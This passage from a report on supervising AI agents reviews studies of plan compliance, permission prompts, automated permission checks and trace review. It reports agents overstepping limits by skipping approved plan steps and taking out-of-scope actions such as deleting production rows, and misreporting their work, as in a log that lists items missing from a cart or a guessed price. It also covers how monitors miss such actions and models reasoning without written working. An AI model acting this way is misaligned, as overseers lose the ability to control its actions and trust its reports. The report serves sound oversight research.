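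They used three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: the household chores of ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks called Mind2Web and WebArena, and SWE-bench Verified, the main set of bugs in Liu and colleagues' study. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, between 12% and 45% of runs preserved the plan, depending on the model. WebArena was the exception, at 42% to 68%. Longer plans survived less often:

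| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 53–92% | 62–73% | 33–48% | 66–85% |
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 59–69% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 40–64% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 18–52% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 5–33% |

The ranges cover the three models, and some of the cells for very short and very long plans contain few runs.

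Agents preserve longer plans less often partly because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with an independent 80% chance of preserving each step would preserve 41% of four-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper than this effect predicts. Gemma preserved half of its plans with four or five steps, so it should have preserved a little over a third of those with six or seven, but it preserved only 5%.

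These percentages also depend on a judgement that people find difficult. Two annotators read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed in 71 of them on whether the agent had kept to its plan (Cohen's kappa 0.35). The program's judgements matched each annotator's about as closely as the annotators' matched each other. In one run, for example, the agent planned to carry two pillows to a sofa one at a time, but it tried to pick up the second while still holding the first, then went back to the plan. Under the program's rules, the attempt counts as a harmless extra action, but a strict reader could call it a departure.

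### Enforcing the plan in software

The harness can give the model one step of the plan at a time, waiting for each result before giving it the next, so that the model can't choose which step comes next. Oota and colleagues built four versions of this. The "predefined" version runs one fixed plan to the end. The "sequential" version may revise the remaining steps after each result. The "hierarchical" version splits the task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker. The "search" version writes up to four competing plans, runs each one from a fresh copy of the environment, and has a language model pick the best run.

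The gains they emphasise come from comparing a plan supplied as text with the best of the four versions on each benchmark. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.44. The fixed plan is closer to what an employee approves, and it did much less:

| DeepSeek-V4's success rate | Plan supplied as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Best enforced version |
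|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |

On WebArena, holding the agent to its first plan lowered its score by 10 points. Enforcing a fixed plan helped the weaker Gemma model far more on ALFWorld, raising its success rate from 15% to 52%.

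Extra attempts explain only a little of search's lead on ALFWorld. When the agent ran three times without a plan and the same judge chose among the runs, it scored 52.6%. But search doesn't represent supervised work well, because an employee who approves one plan hasn't approved three others, and no harness can reset the environment after the agent has sent emails.

Enforcing a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes it. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed two steps before it stopped or ran out of actions. It finished 0.5% of these plans, in the only set of runs for which Oota and colleagues report completion. Yet this version fixed the most bugs, so a bug fix can succeed without some of the later steps. In the database job, the row count and the check of the recipient list come late, so they are among the steps the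 agent is most likely to miss if it runs out of actions.

### When removing a plan changes little

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows that testing whether a plan matters by removing it and seeing what changes can badly understate how closely an agent follows instructions.

They chose situations in which an agent had two useful pieces of information to look up, A and B, and could look them up in either order. A customer-service agent might have two orders to inspect. One plan put A first, and a second plan, identical except for that priority, put B first. In a third condition the agent had no plan. Li and colleagues recorded which item the agent looked up, and defined two measures. With p_A for the probability of choosing A,

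priority switching: D_A = p_A(A-first plan) − p_A(B-first plan)

plan removal: R_A = p_A(A-first plan) − p_A(no plan).

On 96 retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan. So

D_A = 90.89 − 0.26 = 90.63 points

R_A = 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99 points.

The agent almost always does what its plan puts first. The second figure is misleading on its own because the agent chose A 84.90% of the time by default, so an A-first plan could raise that rate by at most 15.10 points. Removing the B-first plan, which went against the default, changed the choice of B by 91.41 points.

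An agent's default choice can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a separate set of 20 retail tasks, Luna without a plan chose A 96.7% of the time when A came first in the customer's list of orders, and never when Li and colleagues reversed the list. The effect of removing the A-first plan therefore rose from 3.3 points to 100, while the effect of switching priorities stayed at 100. Even responsive agents weren't perfectly consistent. Given the same plan twice on the retail tasks, Luna acted differently about 5% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 13%.

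Responding to a plan also didn't reliably make agents more successful. Li and colleagues let three models finish 40 tasks under each condition, three times over, for a total of 1,080 runs. These are four of the nine combinations of model and task type:

| Tasks and model | D_A (points) | Success, no plan | Success, A first | Success, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
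| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Office and travel apps, GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Office and travel apps, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Across all nine comparisons, having a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 points. The design makes large gains unlikely, because both lookups were useful and their order did not affect the records. Success depends mostly on how the agent then interprets the information and acts on it. The samples are also too small to rule out a real benefit or harm on the retail and airline tasks. On the airline tasks, Gemini used about 50% more tokens with a plan than without one.

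### Reconciling the three studies

Liu and colleagues found partial compliance, Oota and colleagues found that most plans are broken, and Li and colleagues found nearly complete control. These findings are compatible, because a single run can produce all three. Suppose the database agent backs up the old database first because the plan says so, then carries out every later subgoal except checking the copy. Five of six phases appear in order, so Liu and colleagues' formula gives (5/6 × 5/6 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.89. Oota and colleagues' program counts the plan as broken. Li and colleagues, who look only at the early choice, would record that the agent followed the plan.

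The plans also differ in length. Li and colleagues measure one choice governed by one sentence, Liu and colleagues use plans with four broad phases, and Oota and colleagues use plans that average between about five and eight steps. The simplest explanation is that agents follow an instruction about what to do next but become less reliable over a long list of steps. The studies can't confirm this because each used different models and tasks. None used a plan that a person had reviewed and approved, and none tested the largest commercial models, which may follow their plans more reliably.

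Some evidence from models' internal states fits this reading. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B with and without the exchange that contained its plan, keeping the rest of the history the same. The difference fell by a factor of four between the first and second actions after the plan. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the difference grew instead. Removing the exchange also shortens the history, which could account for part of the difference in both models.

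### When a departure is a fault

Felder and colleagues draw on a long tradition of research on human work that treats plans as resources people adapt as circumstances change. Agents also need some freedom to adapt their plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had agents work on live websites, where pages often differ from what a plan assumes. After each subgoal, a language model checked whether the agent had achieved it. Letting the agent revise its plan once, after repeated attempts had failed, substantially raised success for all three models they tested.

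In a coding example from Liu and colleagues, some agents couldn't write a correct test for a bug and kept patching and failing that test. Without a plan, the same agents skipped the test and fixed the bug. This may have been good judgement, or the agents may have remembered the fix from training. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance is useful as a warning signal and that developers shouldn't train agents to maximise it.

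*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a language-model judge to assess a revised plan by checking what triggered the change, whether that justified replanning, and whether the new plan is a necessary and efficient correction of the problem. These criteria separate adaptation from drift, which has no trigger, but they leave out what the user cares about. For example, when the copying script crashes on a malformed date, deleting the affected records is an efficient response to a real problem, but the employee would still object to it.

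A supervisor also needs to ask whether the person who approved the plan would have accepted the change if they had known what the agent learned. If the new tables already exist, the agent can skip creating them. But if the row counts don't match and the agent decides that the gap is too small to matter, it is overruling the employee on the question the check was meant to settle. The condition for separability helps here too, because a change within a subgoal can safely be left to the agent if it doesn't affect the value of the rest of the task.

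### Enforcement, reminders and renewed approval

Enforcement gives the strongest guarantee, but only about the order of steps. It can't correct a bad plan, and the WebArena results show the harm it can do when the plan is wrong. A narrower form avoids most of that harm. The harness could refuse to run `send_email` until it has received matching row counts from both databases, because sending the email too early is the only ordering mistake in the plan that nobody can repair later. The agent would be free to arrange the rest of its work.

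Reminders take little effort and raised success in all four of Liu and colleagues' models, but an agent can ignore a reminder just as it ignored the plan. Reminders also seem to depend on the agent still having the rest of its history. When a run gets too long for the model's context, harnesses delete or summarise older messages. In Mehta and Datta's test on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when the harness kept only the latest messages. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding reminders gave 24.7%. The four conditions weren't closely matched, but the results suggest that an agent needs a record of its past actions at least as much as it needs its plan.

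Renewed approval suits changes that depend on the user's wishes. Magentic-UI requests it whenever the agent replans. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a more selective workflow. If the plan leaves a consequential choice open, the agent must ask about it before starting any dependent work. Tool failures and material adjustments to the plan trigger a review at the end of the agent's turn, before it reports its results. In the database job, this review would come too late if the adjustment affected the emails, so a change to any irreversible action needs approval before the agent carries it out.

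This works only if someone notices that the plan has changed. When an agent writes a new plan after a crash, the harness can ask for approval then. But in many of Oota and colleagues' runs, the agent left out a step and carried on without writing a new plan to approve. Software would have to detect the omission by comparing the run with the plan, and two people reading the same run often disagreed about whether it matched. The comparison is much easier for steps that leave a definite record. For example, a program can check whether a count ran on both databases before the first email. If the plan the employee approves names such steps explicitly, the harness can check that the agent followed them.

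## Approving individual tool calls

The plan for the database job includes the step "copy the records", but the employee doesn't see the command that does the copying until a permission prompt appears for it. The employee can then prevent the harm by refusing the call, but only if they can tell that something is wrong.

### Which calls trigger a prompt

Most agents can read and search without asking but need permission to change something. Claude Code originally asked before every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Its manual mode still asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network (Anthropic, *Permission modes*). Other products ask at different points. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission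 setting covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode operates a remote browser, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser.

Users can change these defaults with standing rules that allow a kind of call, deny it or require approval for it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks first for a matching rule that denies the call, then for one that requires approval, then for one that allows it. A user can therefore allow database commands but still deny the ones that delete tables. The harness enforces the rules, so they hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

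A practical way to choose the rules is to ask whether anyone can undo the call and how far its effects reach. For the database job, that might give:

| Call | Can someone undo it? | What it affects | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rows in either database | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Allow |
| Create tables in the new database | Yes, by deleting them | A database nobody uses yet | Allow |
| Run the copying script | Yes, by emptying the tables and starting again | The new database, if the script is correct | Ask |
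| Delete the old database | Only if the backup works | Everyone who uses the records | Ask |
| Email the customers | No | People outside the company | Ask |
| Upload records to an outside service | No | Customers' privacy | Deny |

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. Most (69.2%) were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never grant administrator access. Some interviewees relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. Approval prompts rarely show whether a backup exists, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make reversibility clearer.

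### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows a command without showing its effects. `python copy_customers.py` looks the same whether the script keeps the no-email field or drops it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

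Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
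| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version of the prompt might state that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the pending call would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. With each of the two fuller prompts, 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps still got through. In a real product, software would also have to work out the combined effect. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

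The approval must apply to the exact call that runs, whatever the prompt shows. Deng, Lu and colleagues examine this requirement in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026).

More information in an approval request helps only if people read it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people may be less careful than they say.

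### Standing rules in practice

Many users respond to frequent prompts by writing very broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any Python script or similar, which is nearly as broad. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of clicking.

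Narrower rules might preserve more control, but people don't necessarily use them to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

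| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Decided on what the model referred | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so they postponed most decisions. They then approved more of the overreaching actions than the other groups did. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, to bring it closer in size to the others.

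### Comparing people with an automated check

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend either to ask users for approval often or to leave decisions to an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. Claude Code's auto mode takes the second approach. A separate language model decides whether to block any call that no rule settles, unless the call is a read or an edit in the project's own folder.

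Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version of auto mode. The checking model received the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, because either might have persuaded it to approve something dangerous. It first gave a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking, then reasoned at more length about any call it had flagged. In tests on real calls, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine calls and missed 17% of 52 calls that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

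In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of this check with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

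People refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. People caught only about 5% of the commands the check missed.

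People also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and some of the decline could come from the kind of tester who gets through 50 prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

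These percentages are rates of harm among the sessions that the safety systems flagged, not among all sessions. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic was already advising careful human review for high-stakes systems, so people doing riskier work may have stayed with manual approval.

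### How much the study shows

The sample is large enough that sampling error leaves the human catch rate between about 12% and 16%. The artificial setting is a bigger source of uncertainty. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so approving a strange command may have seemed harmless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. An engineer who sees the name of their own production database in a command has a warning that the testers lacked.

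People did much better in the other two studies. They refused 45% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' plainest prompt and 59.6% of overreaching actions when Yan asked about every one. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's deserved refusal, and people probably look harder when they keep finding problems. Dangerous calls are rare in ordinary work, as they were in Anthropic's study, so its low figure may be more realistic in this respect.

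Anthropic was also assessing its own product, which it had designed to block dangerous commands, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked in this study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% makes it unlikely that it did so, although that figure came from Anthropic employees' own sessions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed on his blog that people get tired of confirming actions, but pointed out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

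The study is good evidence that the check catches plainly dangerous commands more often than a typical person clicking through prompts does. It is much weaker evidence about how the check compares with an expert who reviews a handful of calls on a system they know.

### Why users reject more plans than calls

The same announcement reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but there are other explanations.

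Some rejections are probably requests for changes. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. If each such request counts as a rejection, as it presumably does, two requests for every three accepted plans would produce a rejection rate of about 40%, even if every user eventually accepted a plan.

A plan also gives people more to disagree with. If users objected to each choice in a plan 3% of the time, as they do with single calls, they would reject 17% of plans with six independent choices and 39% of plans with 16. Users could therefore reject plans more often than single calls without reviewing the plans more closely.

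Users see far fewer plans than permission prompts, so reviewing plans may tire them less. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's study fits this explanation. Yan's results don't, since people who received ten prompts approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than people who received 18. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that appears after 50.

Neither percentage measures how well people judge. Most calls are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Rejecting many plans doesn't show good judgement, since people in the plan-review studies were poor at predicting which plans would work. An experiment could separate the explanations by planting known flaws in both plans and calls and varying how many of each a person reviews. Until then, the safest explanation for much of the gap is probably that people reject plans they want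 to edit, because the interface offers rejection as the way to request a change.

### When the instructions are ambiguous

Anthropic planted commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous, but an ordinary command can also do harm if it is aimed at the wrong target. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the automated check on such cases in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine jobs such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service. The user's aim is clear, but the request leaves open which objects it covers, how widely the action may affect other things or how risky it is.

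The check missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some of these misses occurred because the check doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The two studies measure different abilities, so an 89% catch rate and an 81% miss rate can both be correct. The text of Anthropic's planted commands was enough to reveal the danger. In AmPermBench, deleting a file could be right if it belonged to the user and wrong if it belonged to a colleague, and the request might not specify whose files to delete. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so their figure doesn't estimate how often the check fails in everyday use. Neither study shows how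 well people would handle the ambiguous requests. The person who made the request knows whose files they meant, and could check the deletion against that if the approval prompt named the files' owner.

In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Missing information was a large factor, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs.

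Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only test files that belonged to a particular user and project. They had each product judge the same actions with and without this sentence:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
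|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figures are imprecise because they cover only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its check approved 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions with the same original requests. The fall in the miss rate since April is therefore weak evidence that the check has improved.

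Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's check approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Showing the checking models the tools' outputs helped only when the scope was also stated. With the scope stated, the outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2% across the models tested. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the check can't identify the job's owner without the output of the earlier query.

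Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were complete, but an employee writing one could easily forget the no-email field.

Since April, Anthropic has also updated the check to use a newer model by default and to test whether a command would discard unsaved changes to code. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Most edits in the project's folder still skip the check.

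### When it is worth asking

A simple calculation helps to decide which calls deserve a prompt. Let p be the chance that a call is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, L the loss if it goes ahead and c the cost of the review. Review pays if

p × d × L > c,

so the loss at which it breaks even is c / (p × d). Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful and a review costs $0.50, which is about 16 seconds of someone's time at $110 an hour. These numbers are only illustrative, but with the catch rates from Anthropic's study they give:

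| Reviewer | Catch rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 89% | $560 |
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $2,900 |
| Person, on average | 13.6% | $3,700 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | $10,000 |

The table uses the same cost for every reviewer to make the catch rates comparable. An automated check costs far less than $0.50, so it's worth running on calls with much smaller possible losses.

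The result varies widely between calls. Counting rows in a database can hardly cause a loss, so it never needs a prompt. For the customer emails, the ambiguity of "affected" might raise the chance of harm to 2%. The break-even loss for an average human reviewer then falls to about $180, and emailing thousands of people who asked for no email could easily cost more.

Asking a person about every call the check has already allowed is much harder to justify. In Anthropic's study, people caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the check would have let through. At the same p and c, the break-even loss is about $88,000. That estimate is rough because it depends on six commands, but it supports reserving human review for calls where the potential loss is very large or where the person has information that the check lacks.

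The formula can also show whether a more informative prompt is worth the extra reading time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the prompt that stated the combined effect raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 75.8% but took twice as long. At the same hourly cost, the extra 17 seconds are worth the expense when the possible loss exceeds about $1,700.

The formula leaves out the harm done by refusing a legitimate call. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although an unnecessary prompt may make people less careful with later ones. Finally, it doesn't account for earlier calls, which often affect the possible loss. Sending the emails is harmful only if the copying dropped the no-email field, so nobody can estimate p for that call without knowing what happened three subgoals earlier.

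### What people still decide

When an automated check screens the calls, people still have to tell it what they want to allow. The employee could say in the request that only customers who need a new password should get an email, except those who asked not to be emailed. Claude Code's check treats a limit stated in conversation as a reason to block a call, even if its usual rules would allow it. But the check rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the limit if the software shortens a long conversation, a problem that a deny rule avoids. Organisations can also list the domains, storage and code repositories they trust, as Anthropic explains in its configuration guide.

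People can also reserve certain decisions for themselves. An ask rule for `send_email` brings up a prompt even when the check rates the call as safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include deleting the old database.

Someone also has to deal with the calls that the check blocks. In Claude Code, a user can approve a blocked action, and the system resumes asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most blocks are likely to be false alarms. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and the check performs as it did in Anthropic's early tests, 10,000 calls would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. A person who gets used to overruling mistaken blocks could easily overrule a correct one.

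Refusals need some explanation as well. If the employee refuses to let the agent upload customer records to a conversion service, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the employee objects to that service or to all outside services. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. The employee could then rule out every outside upload, and the agent would have to convert the records on the company's own machines.

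## Watching a run and checking it afterwards

An employee who lets most tool calls run without an approval prompt can still stop the agent partway through or correct its work at the end. Either way, they first have to notice that something is wrong. In the studies so far, people often missed errors even when they had a full record of the run.

### Stopping a run and taking over

A Magentic-UI user can pause the agent and take over its browser, and a Claude Code user can interrupt the agent and type a correction. Both work only if the person reacts before the action takes effect. The copying script in the database job might run for several minutes, so an employee who sees error messages has time to stop it. The call that sends the emails may finish within seconds, before the employee has read it. Interruption therefore suits actions that are slow or reversible.

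It also requires someone to watch, and many users would rather do something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour. Eight of them wanted to leave it running and come back later, largely because it was slow. One said that once they had missed a moment in the run, it was hard to go back and work out what had happened.

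### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to study how people's supervision of an agent changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

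Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It concludes that good oversight doesn't require people to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users could stop a bad action by refusing it and had less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

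The interruption rate doesn't measure what share of the agent's errors users catch. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The data don't show how many of the other turns contained an error that the user missed.

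The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in 11%. But an agent asks only about doubts it recognises, so one that doesn't realise the no-email field matters won't ask whether to keep it.

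Interruption can probably replace approval for much of the work in a coding project, where people can test a change before releasing it. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise. Interruption can't replace approval for irreversible calls, such as sending the customer emails, but these seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. A product could ask for approval of those calls and leave the rest to interruption without prompting people often, although an earlier mistake can still make an irreversible call harmful.

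### What a trace shows and leaves out

A person returning to a finished run relies on the trace. In Magentic-UI, the trace contains the plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots taken at regular intervals, and a final answer. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

The trace mainly records what the agent did, so the reviewer has to work out what it didn't do. The agent may never have opened the best source, or it may have guessed a price after failing to find it. It may also have made unstated assumptions. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' agent looked up prices for an aquarium in Seattle, it consistently assumed that the user lived outside Washington State, because getting the resident price required ticking a box. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, it assumed that the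 user was a resident.

The text of a trace can also be wrong. In one run, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two, and the user believed the log.

Many traces include reasoning that the model writes as it works, but they can't show reasoning it never writes down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in AISI's tests to solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models tested earlier. A reviewer of such a model would still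 have its tool calls and their results, but less explanation of why it made those calls.

### Errors that users missed

In the first of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants run three tasks at once, to imitate how people might use an agent while busy. The participants all worked at a large technology company and knew about agents. They could edit plans, take over the browser and try again, but about half of the completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

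| Task | Attempts with a wrong result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | The cart didn't match the log |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out how much annual aquarium passes would save a family | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated the child's price |

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium runs. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Only two people noticed the assumption about residency. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

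Some people saw a problem and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. Another saw that one of the six recipes was missing but thought five was good enough, which may have been sensible. Several people also changed what they wanted after seeing the results, so a reviewer's idea of a correct result can differ from both the original request and the researchers' answer.

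### Three shorter displays

Nine of the 12 participants found parts of the record too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. For the second study, the researchers made three summaries by hand:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short paragraph, with phrases that linked to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

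Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could open the full trace whenever they wanted.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Its lead over the flowchart in catching wrong answers was six judgements out of 23. Each display came with different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to check. Participants also thought aloud, which affected the times.

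Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and comparing the totals is a reasonable approach, even if one of the prices is a guess. The flowchart showed this approach clearly but made it easy to miss the guess.

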